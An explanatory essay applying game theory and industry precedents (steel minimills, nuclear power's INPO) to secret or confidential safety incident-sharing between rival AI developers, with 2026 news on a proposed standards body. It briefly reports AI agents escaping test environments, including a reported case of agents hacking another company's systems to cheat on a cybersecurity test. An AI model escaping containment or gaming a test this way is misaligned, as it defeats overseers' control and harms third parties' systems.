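# Secret Safety Cooperation Between Rival AI Developers: What Holds It Together and What Breaks It

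## What quiet safety cooperation between AI developers is

Quiet safety cooperation is when rival AI developers help each other avoid failures out of public view. One company might warn another about something that went wrong, or the two might test each other's models. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete for customers, researchers and investment. But they build and test those systems in broadly similar ways, so a failure at one company may well be about to happen at another.

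Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent (a model that acts by itself through software tools) in a sealed test environment, and the agent escapes. Engineers shut it down, then find and close the gap it used. They have good reason to think that a rival uses much the same set-up and will run a similar test within weeks. By calling the rival, the developer could help it avoid the same accident, but would also reveal that it lost control of its own agent. The rival could then tell a journalist, a customer or a regulator. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

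### Incidents, reports and tests

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, escapes its limits or comes close to doing either. Events that only come close are called near misses, and often nobody outside the company sees them. If a monitoring system had stopped the agent just before it used the gap, that would have been a near miss. The rival could learn almost as much from it as from a real escape, and the developer could keep it quiet far more easily.

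Incident-sharing means that one developer tells another about its own safety incidents in enough detail for the other to act on. For example, a useful report of a containment problem would name the misconfigured component and explain how the agent found it, not just say that a problem happened in July. This detail is risky to share because it can show a competitor how a model works or how capable it is, which is usually called capability leakage.

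In cross-testing, two developers run safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The rival may find a fault before the model's owner knows about it, whereas in incident-sharing the owner already knows and has to decide whether to tell other developers.

Either kind of cooperation can be covert or confidential. In a covert arrangement, the parties hide its existence from the public and from regulators. For example, the security chiefs of two developers might agree over dinner to message each other after every escape, and put nothing on paper. Price-fixing cartels typically work this way. In a confidential arrangement, outsiders know the arrangement exists but its contents stay private. One example is the information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. Parties to a confidential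 arrangement can sign a contract, hire an auditor and take a breach to court. Parties to a covert one can do very little of this without revealing it, so they have to hold it together themselves.

Cooperation can also be tacit, meaning the parties never agreed to it. Suppose developer A finds a serious flaw in developer B's public model and tells B privately instead of publishing it. A few months later, B finds a flaw in A's model and does the same. Neither promised to do this, but each may have come to expect it of the other. One label isn't enough to classify an arrangement, because "covert" and "confidential" describe what outsiders know, while "tacit" describes what passed between the parties. Tacit cooperation can even be public, as when two developers both start publishing their test failures because each sees the other doing it.

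### Why neither developer shares in a single round

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its simplest tools are enough to show what is difficult about the phone call.

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each had one incident this quarter that the other could learn from. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to report its incident. The developer that receives a report gains b = 6, by avoiding an accident or saving engineering time. The sender loses c = 2, through embarrassment, capability leakage and the risk that the story gets out. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary, but the argument holds as long as b > c > 0.

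It seems safe to assume that c is above zero. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, attorney general Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". The suit shows how incidents can hurt a developer once the authorities know about them, but not how much telling one rival in private would hurt, since that depends on how likely the rival is to keep quiet.

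If both developers share, each gains 6 and loses 2, for a payoff of 4. If only A shares, A loses 2 and B gains 6. If neither shares, both payoffs are 0. Each pair in the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| **A withholds** | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by sharing and 6 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −2 by sharing and 0 by withholding. A therefore does better by withholding whatever B does. The difference is always 2, which is what A loses by writing the report, because the report helps only B and doesn't make B more likely to share. B is in the same position, so both withhold and get 0, although they could have had 4 each by sharing.

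This structure is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both stay silent than if both confess. The outcome in which both developers withhold is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone switched to sharing, its payoff would drop from 0 to −2. Mutual sharing is not an equilibrium, because A could raise its payoff from 4 to 6 by switching to withholding. The two outcomes in which only one developer shares aren't equilibria either, because that developer could raise its payoff from −2 to 0 by withholding.

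Talking beforehand doesn't change this. A and B can each promise to share if the other does, but each still gains 2 by breaking the promise.

Many people who run safety teams may want a rival to avoid a dangerous accident even if helping it hurts their own employer somewhat. The example can include this concern. If A counts each unit of benefit to B as worth some fraction w of a unit to itself, then A gains 6w from sending a report and loses 2, so it will share whenever w is above one third. The dilemma therefore arises only for developers that care about a competitor's safety less than that. It's hard to know where real companies fall, partly because the engineer who would like to share a report may not be the person who decides, and lawyers also have a say.

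The example simplifies in other ways. Real incidents don't arrive in matching pairs, and a developer can send a vague or misleading report instead of none. Perhaps most important, B may never find out that A had anything to report.

### What might change the answer

Three things could make sharing worthwhile for a self-interested developer: future dealings, shared damage, and secrets that each side holds about the other.

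A and B will probably meet again. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, and each can base its next move on what the other did before. A can share this quarter and stop if B sends nothing back. B still gains 2 today by withholding, but it risks losing the 4 it could get in every later quarter.

The weight a developer gives that risk depends on its discount factor, δ, which is how much a payoff next period is worth today on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 4 next quarter is worth 3.6 now, and the same payoff in two quarters is worth 3.24. The discount factor also includes the chance that the arrangement lasts until the next period. A developer that values next quarter's payoffs at 95% of today's, but sees a one-in-five chance that the arrangement will collapse before then, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Developers that expect a merger, a lawsuit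 or a decisive lead over their rivals would have a lower δ.

Stopping cooperation with a partner who cheats is a mild form of deterrence, the use of a threat to prevent an act. Deterrence works only if the target believes the threat and expects to lose more from the penalty than it would gain from the act. Developer A gains 2 by withholding an incident. If A expects a penalty of 10 with probability 0.3, its average loss is 3, which is enough to deter it. If the probability falls to 0.1, the average loss is only 1, and A withholds. The detection probability, q, is the chance per period that a partner notices a withheld incident. It could be very low for near misses that only insiders saw.

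Shared damage gives A a reason to warn B that requires no promise or goodwill. If an accident at B frightens the public or brings emergency rules down on the whole industry, A loses something too. This loss is called spillover. To the extent that A's warning prevents the accident, A is partly protecting itself, and some of the 6 that went only to B in the table comes back to A.

Sharing incidents creates mutually held secrets. After a few exchanges, A has a file on B's failures and B has one on A's, and either could publish. Each file then serves as a hostage, the term for something a party stands to lose if it breaks a promise. This only partly fits the phone-call problem, because a developer can betray its partner either by leaking the partner's incidents or by withholding its own. If B leaks, A can publish its file on B in return. It is less clear that this threat would get B to share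 its next incident, since doing so would give A more to publish.

### The September 2026 talks

There is very little evidence about how often quiet safety cooperation happens. No covert incident-sharing arrangement between AI developers has been publicly confirmed. In the closest public episode, in September 2026, the companies were discussing a standards body, as far as anyone has reported.

It began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing an American standards body that would test advanced models before release. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Scripps News, industry would fund it and the government would oversee it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

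On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, publicly committed the company to building voluntary standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also called for a legal duty to notify the affected organisation when a model breaks through its security and gets into protected systems, and for federal reporting of other serious incidents. He said OpenAI was developing its own framework for reporting consequential misalignment incidents, in which a model pursues an objective against its developers' intentions or limits. The duty to notify victims would not warn a rival that runs the same faulty set-up but has not been attacked.

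Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models. Within days The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had been in talks since before Amodei's call. Scripps News carried a similar account from CNN's sources, who said that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks and that they were continuing with or without the Trump administration. The companies declined to comment or did not respond.

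At a briefing in Washington on 15 September, Lehane said on the record that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. He cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety. He also said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, but Amodei had suggested that the government consider an exemption, and two senators had proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control and certain other threats. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind immediately replied to Bloomberg.

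An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC the same day that the discussions dated from Hassabis's July proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. This is roughly consistent with "several weeks". OpenAI also confirmed that the work concerned a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

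The existence of the talks, the names of the three companies, the rough starting date and the general subject are on record, mostly on OpenAI's word. Lehane gave no details of what the cooperation involved, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported that the companies had published no joint text on the scope, duration or aims of the talks, and had not announced whether they would exchange safety test results or adopt binding rules. It also said the cooperation did not extend to trading commercial secrets, but that is hard to check without a published text.

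On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the companies now hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. It was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the body would cover pre-release model tests, auditor accreditation and rules on how developers report their safety incidents. She added that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the story and that the body's enforcement powers were still undefined. A longer summary by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, listed among the open questions who the members would be and whether the authority would run tests itself.

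A standard for reporting incidents could be a step towards incident-sharing, depending on who receives the reports. They could go to a regulator, the authority's own staff or the other members, and the choice greatly affects how much the sender loses by reporting.

The public commitments that followed have the same gap. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, signed an international pledge whose terms included providing "early warnings". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* doesn't specify who would receive them. A separate White House accord covers all three companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that, under milestones the White House announced on 3 December, each signatory is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have a board committee review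 its compliance by the end of January 2027. Those milestones provide for separate oversight of each company and don't require any of them to warn a competitor.

The September talks could have been the visible part of a secret pact, but the fact that they were undisclosed is very weak evidence for one. Quiet meetings would be about equally likely whether the three companies had a covert arrangement to share incidents or were only negotiating over a standards body, with Meta lobbying against the idea and the White House undecided. OpenAI's own behaviour perhaps slightly favours the innocent reading, since it announced its wish to work with rivals on 9 September and confirmed the talks six days later, and people with a pact to hide would usually rather not draw attention to their meetings. But this is weak evidence too, because openly acknowledged talks about standards would also be convenient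 cover for a private exchange between the same people.

The lack of any confirmed pact is also inconclusive. A successful covert arrangement leaves nothing for outsiders to find, so the public record would look about equally empty whether there were a few or none.

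## Trading incident reports over repeated rounds

In a single round, developers A and B both withhold their incident reports, although each would earn 4 if both shared. Now suppose they face the same choice every quarter, with no fixed end, and each shares until the other withholds a report, then never shares again. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

If B follows the rule and A shares every quarter, A earns b − c = 4 each time. With discounting, the whole stream is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ). If A withholds now, it earns b = 6 this quarter. B then stops sharing, A has no reason to share either, and both earn 0 from then on. So A keeps sharing if

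(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b

In the running example, the threshold c/b is 2/6, or one third, which is easy to meet. A developer with the δ of 0.76 worked out earlier would get about 16.7 by sharing and 6 by withholding.

Repetition makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A expects B to withhold whatever happens, A does best by withholding too, so permanent silence is still an equilibrium however patient the two are. Carrying out the threat to stop sharing also hurts B, which gives up 4 a quarter. If A thinks B would accept an apology and resume sharing, A has much less to fear from withholding.

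### When silence looks like a quiet quarter

The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that B always knows when A has withheld something. B gets no report whether A had no incident this quarter or had one and hid it.

B may still find out from a journalist, a former employee of A or a court filing. When California sued OpenAI, any company trading reports with OpenAI could have checked the incidents cited in the suit against what OpenAI had told it. The detection probability, q, is the chance that B finds out in any of these ways before the next quarter. Suppose for now that B never suspects A wrongly.

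Write V for the value of continuing cooperation, (b − c)/(1 − δ). A's two options this quarter are worth:

- share: (b − c) + δV
- withhold once: b + δ(1 − q)V

By withholding, A saves c today and loses δqV on average. It therefore shares if δqV ≥ c. Putting in the value of V and rearranging gives

δ ≥ c/(c + q(b − c))

When q = 1, the threshold is c/b again. When q = 0.2, it is 2/(2 + 0.8), or about 0.71. The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to withhold reports every quarter until B catches it.

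The last column below is for a developer that values next quarter's payoffs as much as today's and worries only that the arrangement might end.

| Chance of noticing (q) | Lowest δ at which A shares | Highest chance of collapse per quarter that A can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 2% |

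The threshold stays below 1 as long as q is above zero, so in theory enough patience can always sustain the arrangement. But at q = 0.01 the developers would have to expect it to last more than twelve years on average. Fear of leaks, or of one company pulling far ahead, could easily push δ below the threshold.

The example also assumes that each developer has something to report every quarter. If useful incidents occur in only a fraction p of quarters, each developer has less future cooperation to lose, and pq replaces q in the formula. With one useful incident a year and q = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.91. Exchanging reports every week wouldn't help much, because there would be no incident to report in most weeks.

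The formula also needs a correction in the opposite direction, because it gives B only one chance to notice each withheld incident, and a secret can come out years later. Take δ = 0.9, at which A shares only if q is at least 5.6%. Suppose an agent's escape has a 5% chance of surfacing in each quarter until it does, and that B will stop sharing whenever it finds out. With later quarters discounted, this deters A as much as a single 34% chance of being found out at once, so A reports the escape. For a near miss that only four engineers saw, the quarterly chance might be 0.5%, which is equivalent to a single chance of about 4.8%, so A hides it.

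This last result depends on how embarrassing a near miss is to report. If reporting one lowers A's payoff by only 1.5 instead of 2, the chance needed falls to about 4.2% and A reports it. Still, repeated dealing probably protects the sharing of near misses less well than the sharing of escapes, which B might have heard about anyway.

### Vague, late and partial reports

A can usually send a partial report instead of a full one or none. For example, it could tell B that "an agent exceeded its permissions in testing" without saying which component failed. Suppose this lowers A's payoff by 0.5 instead of 2, and raises B's by 1 instead of 6. A is then better off by 1.5 than if it had sent a full report.

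With δ = 0.9, the future cooperation at stake is worth 36 today. If B notices outright silence with probability 0.2, A loses 7.2 on average by staying silent and saves 2, so it won't stay silent. But B may be much less likely to conclude that a short, vague report is dishonest. If that probability is 0.03, A loses about 1.1 on average by being vague and saves 1.5, so it will send the vague report. If B does the same, both can still say that they share reports, but each earns 0.5 a quarter instead of 4.

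Lateness works in a similar way. If B will run a similar test within weeks, a report that arrives after two months is worth very little. A can explain the delay by saying that its engineers were still investigating, and this will often be true. A can also pad its record with trivial incidents, particularly if the partners judge each other by the number of reports.

Precise terms would make some of this easier to catch. The partners could agree that a report must name the misconfigured component, explain how the agent found it, and arrive within ten days of the first internal alert. B can see at once whether a report names the component, but it can't check whether the report met the deadline, because the time of the first alert is in A's logs.

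B could also answer a vague report with a vague one instead of ending the exchange. This is a weaker deterrent, but it does less harm if B has misjudged A.

### False alarms

B may well misjudge A. It might hear a false rumour of an incident, or A might have had an incident without noticing it. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) allows for the second possibility in its model of firms that share security information. An outsider sometimes spots a flaw that the firm has missed, which makes an honest firm look dishonest.

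Cartels have the same problem. Clarke (1983) cites the economist George Stigler's point that when firms are unsure of market conditions, apparent cheating on a cartel may just be unusual data. The best-known treatment is *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), which models a cartel where each firm knows its own output but sees only the market price. A low price could mean that another firm has secretly produced more than it promised, or just that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all go back to competitive output for a set time and then return to the agreement.

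In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand triggers every price war. The firms can infer this, but they still have to go through with it, because if they forgave every low price, each could overproduce without penalty and the cartel would collapse.

The same logic applies to incident reports. Let f be the chance per quarter that an honest exchange ends because of a false suspicion. Then withholding only raises the chance of a breakdown from f to q. If a breakdown is permanent, the condition becomes

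δ ≥ c/(c(1 − f) + (q − f)(b − c))

With q = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.80. Once f passes about 0.13, no developer is patient enough, even though B is still more likely to suspect a cheat than an honest partner. Honest developers also lose more than the rise in the threshold implies. With δ = 0.9, the arrangement is worth 40 to each of them without false alarms and about 27.6 when f = 0.05.

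A temporary suspension recovers some of this loss. With these numbers, the shortest suspension that still deters cheating is six quarters, which makes the arrangement worth about 33. The two developers would then spend about 23% of their time not warning each other, even though neither had ever withheld a report. An accident that a report would have prevented could happen during a suspension.

It may be better to suspend less often. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti later studied the best agreement a cartel could sustain when it sees only prices. Pearce, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (yyasuda, 2010), explains that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly is generally less efficient, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. For example, if B acts only on firm evidence, such as a document, this might halve q to 0.1 but cut f to 0.005. Even if the penalty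 were a permanent break, A would still share at δ = 0.9, and the arrangement would be worth about 38. So B should probably ignore most rumours and react severely to proof.

### When only one partner holds the suspicion

Everyone in Green and Porter's cartel sees the same price, so they all know when a price war has started. Two AI developers have no such common signal. If B hears a rumour and stops sharing, A sees only that B has stopped and may conclude that B is the cheat.

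Naghizadeh and Liu compare the two situations. In their model, any number of firms decide each round whether to disclose all their security information or conceal some of it, and each round is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that conceals information raises suspicion with probability α, which is more than one half, and a firm that discloses everything raises it with a smaller probability ε. α and ε play the same roles as q and f.

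In the version with a public rating, a monitor forms these suspicions and publishes them. Firms that are patient enough can then come close to the payoffs of full disclosure. In the two-firm example that Naghizadeh and Liu work through, a bad rating for one firm lowers its future payoff and raises the other's. This wastes less than a price war, in which every firm loses. Honest firms still sometimes get bad ratings, which lower their future payoffs.

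The necessary swing in payoffs is proportional to the cost of disclosure divided by α − ε. With a disclosure cost of 2, an α of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, the swing is 2.5 in the model's units. With the earlier values of 0.2 for α and 0.05 for ε, it is about 13. The assumption that α exceeds one half is optimistic for near misses, but the proof works as long as α and ε differ. Naghizadeh and Liu leave open exactly how much more patient the firms must be when monitoring is poor.

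In the version without a monitor, each firm forms a private opinion of every other firm and announces it after each round. A firm's announcements never affect its own payoff, so it has no reason to lie. Patient firms can again come close to full disclosure, but this proof needs at least three firms, because when one of two firms has cheated, a third has to help judge which one it was.

Three companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would be just enough to compare notes on who has been honest. Two companies with a private channel would be too few, although Naghizadeh and Liu point to newer mathematical results that don't require announcements. If the arrangement were covert, the companies would also have to hide these conversations. An outside body could instead issue a common rating, but it would have to know about the arrangement.

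### Free-riding, and competition that helps

So far b and c have been fixed numbers. Economists who study the sharing of computer security information have asked where the benefits and costs come from, and they have reached different conclusions.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to make a breach less likely. Each firm can share some portion of what it learns, which helps the other firm as if that firm had spent more itself. Sharing causes no embarrassment, and neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach, so sharing should be easier than in the running example. Both firms gain if an outside body can enforce sharing without cost.

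Left to choose for themselves, though, the firms share nothing. A small example based on the paper's equations shows why. Suppose each firm would spend 100 on security if it were alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends about 67 and gets the equivalent of 33 from the other, for a total of 100. If firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 must spend 100 again. Firm 1 now gets 50 from firm 2 and needs to spend only 50, about 17 less than when both shared.

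The same thing could happen with AI incidents. If A sends B good warnings, B might cut its own testing and have less to send back. Gordon and colleagues also give a numerical case in which sharing makes a breach slightly more likely, because the receiving firm cuts its security spending so much. The firm is still better off financially, but people outside it might not be, which matters a great deal if the breach is an escaped agent.

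Their proposed solution is to charge each member for the losses the others actually suffer, minus the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. This gives each member a direct reason to prevent accidents elsewhere. Somebody would have to verify the losses and collect the money, which is hard to imagine in an arrangement that its members deny having.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers in the model. Two firms that sell similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Sharing has a leakage cost, since customers may hear about the sender's breaches and leave. But it also makes customers more confident in the other firm's product, because they know the two are cooperating.

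The sender benefits because the other firm, facing stronger demand, raises its price, and the sender can then raise its own. The more easily customers can switch between the two products, the more the firms gain from softening price competition in this way. Under the model's assumptions, closer rivals therefore share more, and so do larger firms, even without any threat of punishment. They never share everything, because the leakage cost eventually becomes too large.

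Fierce competition encourages sharing in the model mostly because customers know about it, so the result may not apply to covert sharing between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A confidential arrangement can reassure customers because its existence is public. If the arrangement were covert, they might notice that products had become safer, but they wouldn't know why. Without the gain in customer confidence, nothing offsets the leakage cost, and the firms in the model share nothing. Less attractively, sharing is profitable partly because customers end up paying higher prices.

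I would put more weight on the free-riding problem that Gordon and colleagues describe for a covert arrangement, and more on Gal-Or and Ghose's result for a public one.

### Engineers who help their rivals

Rivals do exchange useful information in practice. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) studied American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He interviewed managers at eleven firms: the four largest, six chosen at random, and one, Quanex, that others had described as unusual. Ten of the eleven said they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. He couldn't check these accounts independently, but they were detailed and very similar.

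The trading usually started when an engineer with a problem called an engineer at another firm to ask for help. The second engineer would refuse if the answer was vital to his firm's position, and would otherwise help if the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Nobody kept exact accounts, but people felt a strong obligation to return a favour. A manager at Bayou Steel said that how much they exchanged depended on what the other side knew, and that it "must be reciprocal".

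Quanex didn't trade. It said it had nothing to learn from the other minimills and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, who kept their secrets. The threshold formula gives a similar result for a developer that is far ahead. If B's reports are worth only 3 to A instead of 6, and q is 0.2, A needs a δ of 0.91 to share. If they are worth less than 2, A won't share at any δ.

Part of the explanation for the minimills is that c was small, because engineers held back anything important. They sometimes misjudged what was important. One firm was earning an extra $140 a ton from a steel shape that no other minimill could roll, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

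The trade also began with a request, which matters because an engineer who asks for help knows whether he got any and can try the advice in his own plant. In the terms used above, q is close to 1. Incident-sharing usually starts with the developer that had the incident. B can't ask about an escape it has never heard of, so it doesn't know that it should have received a report.

Developers could try to copy the minimills by asking questions. B might ask A whether any of its agents had escaped a test environment through a package server, a machine that supplies software to that environment. Lying would be riskier for A than staying silent, because B would remember the lie if the truth came out. But a question specific enough to be useful is already close to an incident report. B's question reveals that it is worried about package servers, most likely because something happened there.

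Economists have also described how competitors can talk honestly without punishing each other, provided each needs the other's latest idea to come up with the next one. Suppose A has an idea that cuts its costs, and a share m of its customers would also consider buying from B. If A tells B the idea, it loses its advantage with those customers, but with probability r B improves on the idea and passes the improvement back, and the conversation continues. Each new idea is worth a fraction v of the one before.

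Measured in units of the current idea's value, keeping quiet gains A an amount m. Talking gains it the expected value of later ideas, which is rv + r²v² and so on, but only from the share 1 − m of customers that it doesn't have to fight over. The sum of that series is rv/(1 − rv). Talking is therefore worthwhile if

(1 − m) × rv/(1 − rv) ≥ m

which simplifies to rv ≥ m. With r = 0.5 and v = 0.95, competitors will talk as long as less than about 47% of their customers overlap. If B could have had its next idea without A's help, A would gain nothing by being honest, and the conversation would never start.

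Some incidents fit this well. Suppose A reports that an agent escaped through a package server while A's engineers are still looking for a complete fix. B tries the same escape on its own system and finds a second route, which it can report back. B couldn't have done this from a vague report, so A has a reason to be precise even if B would never catch it being vague. Once A has closed the gap completely, B has much less to add, and A's reason to report is gone. The large AI developers probably also share many customers, which makes the condition harder to meet.

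The same theory predicts that companies share their most valuable information least widely. When B passes a well-developed idea to a third company, it gives away everything that it and A worked out and gets perhaps one improvement in return. With the same r and v, and a customer overlap of only 10%, the two companies that developed an idea keep it to themselves once it has gone through seven steps. Two AI developers might therefore work out together how agents keep escaping and not tell a third developer that runs the same software.

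Incident reports also differ from steel-making advice in how they reflect on the engineer's company. Explaining a better furnace roof makes an engineer look competent, but explaining how an agent escaped reveals a failure that her employer's lawyers may want to keep quiet. Von Hippel found that minimill managers generally knew about the trading and approved of it, whereas engineers in some other industries traded more or less in secret. AI engineers might well trade secretly when the problem is small and technical, such as a bad default setting in a tool that both companies use. They seem less likely to report a serious escape without asking permission, and the people they would have to ask are more likely to refuse.

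## When one developer's accident harms its rivals

An accident at developer B can also hurt its rival A. It might lead to new rules for the whole industry, and customers who can't tell which companies are careful might trust all of them less. An escaped agent could also damage something A uses, such as a cloud provider or a software library. A manager at A who stops an engineer from telling B about an escape at A may be assuming that a similar escape at B would hurt only B.

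Let L be the loss that an accident at B would cause A in these ways, and let g be the value of the customers who would leave B for A afterwards. The accident then costs A L − g overall. If a warning from A lowers the chance of the accident by Δp, it saves A Δp(L − g) on average. Sending the warning costs c, so A does better by warning B when

Δp(L − g) > c

Suppose that Δp = 0.05, L = 60 and c = 2. If g = 10, the warning is worth 0.05 × (60 − 10) = 2.5 to A, which is more than its cost of 2, so A will send it even if the two companies never deal with each other again. If g = 30, the warning is worth only 1.5, and A withholds it. A breaks even at g = 20.

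With g = 10, A would warn B even about a near miss that only four engineers saw, because A's choice no longer depends on whether B would notice a withheld report. A also has a reason to be precise. In the earlier example, sending a vague report lowered A's payoff by 0.5 and gave B a sixth of the benefit of a full one. If it also gave A a sixth of the protection, A would gain only about 0.42 from it, less than the 0.5 it lost, so A would send the full report.

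When g = 30, spillover still offsets 1.5 of the 2 that A loses by sharing a report, so A gains only 0.5 by withholding it. If the two developers deal with each other every quarter and q = 0.2, the lowest δ at which A shares falls from 0.71 to about 0.31.

A's incentive to warn B is fragile because A has to guess whether B has the same gap. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that it does, Δp halves to 0.025. The warning is then worth only 1.25, even with g = 10, so A keeps quiet.

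L and g also depend on the kind of accident. If B's agent deleted one customer's files, some customers might move to A and few legislators would notice. g could then exceed L, in which case A would stay silent even if it could warn B without effort or risk. If the agent shut down a hospital, new rules for every developer would be much more likely. So A has the most reason to warn B about the worst accidents, and may have no reason to warn it about smaller failures, which probably happen more often.

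### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Before 1979, American utilities with nuclear plants had little to do with each other's safety. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees reports that officials recalled each utility as an "island unto itself". In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

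INPO's founding chairman said the Three Mile Island accident had made the utilities realise that an event at any plant could affect every other plant. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", he said, in a passage from Rees that Barnett and King quote in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). The utilities were hostages because none could protect itself from an accident elsewhere, not because any had handed over secrets for another to hold. The loss was very large. As Barnett and King noted in 2008, regulators had not approved a new American nuclear plant since the accident.

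After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the US Oil Spill Commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and described how INPO's reviews worked at the time. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report.

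INPO showed its assessments only to utility chief executives and site managers. When a finding had a lesson for other plants, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the site. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

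INPO is therefore confidential rather than covert. Removing the site's name lowers c, which is how much a utility loses when its failures are passed on. Inspecting plants instead of waiting for utilities to report on themselves raises q.

Rees calls this communitarian regulation, meaning roughly that the companies act as a community and hold each other to shared standards, and he judges it a surprising success. Safety certainly improved. World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that INPO's chief executive told the Oil Spill Commission that a typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none, and that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen sixfold. But he was describing his own organisation's record, and there was no similar group of reactors outside INPO to compare it with. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a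 campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from shared fate. The utilities buy insurance against damage at their own sites from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. In 2010 it charged lower premiums to sites with top INPO grades, so a utility gained from a good grade even if no other plant ever had an accident. The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, but that is weak evidence that shared fate kept them in, because a utility that left would have risked losing its cover.

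INPO also had a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. Its concerns eventually led the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO then criticised the company's management so harshly that several executives lost their jobs. An accident elsewhere in the industry would have hurt Philadelphia Electric as much as any other utility, and its peers had pressed it to improve, but the plant closed only after the federal order.

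The utilities probably founded INPO, and their chief executives probably cared about each other's grades, because an accident at one utility would harm them all. Insurance and the NRC seem to explain much of why reluctant utilities did what INPO told them. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so g was probably close to zero.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

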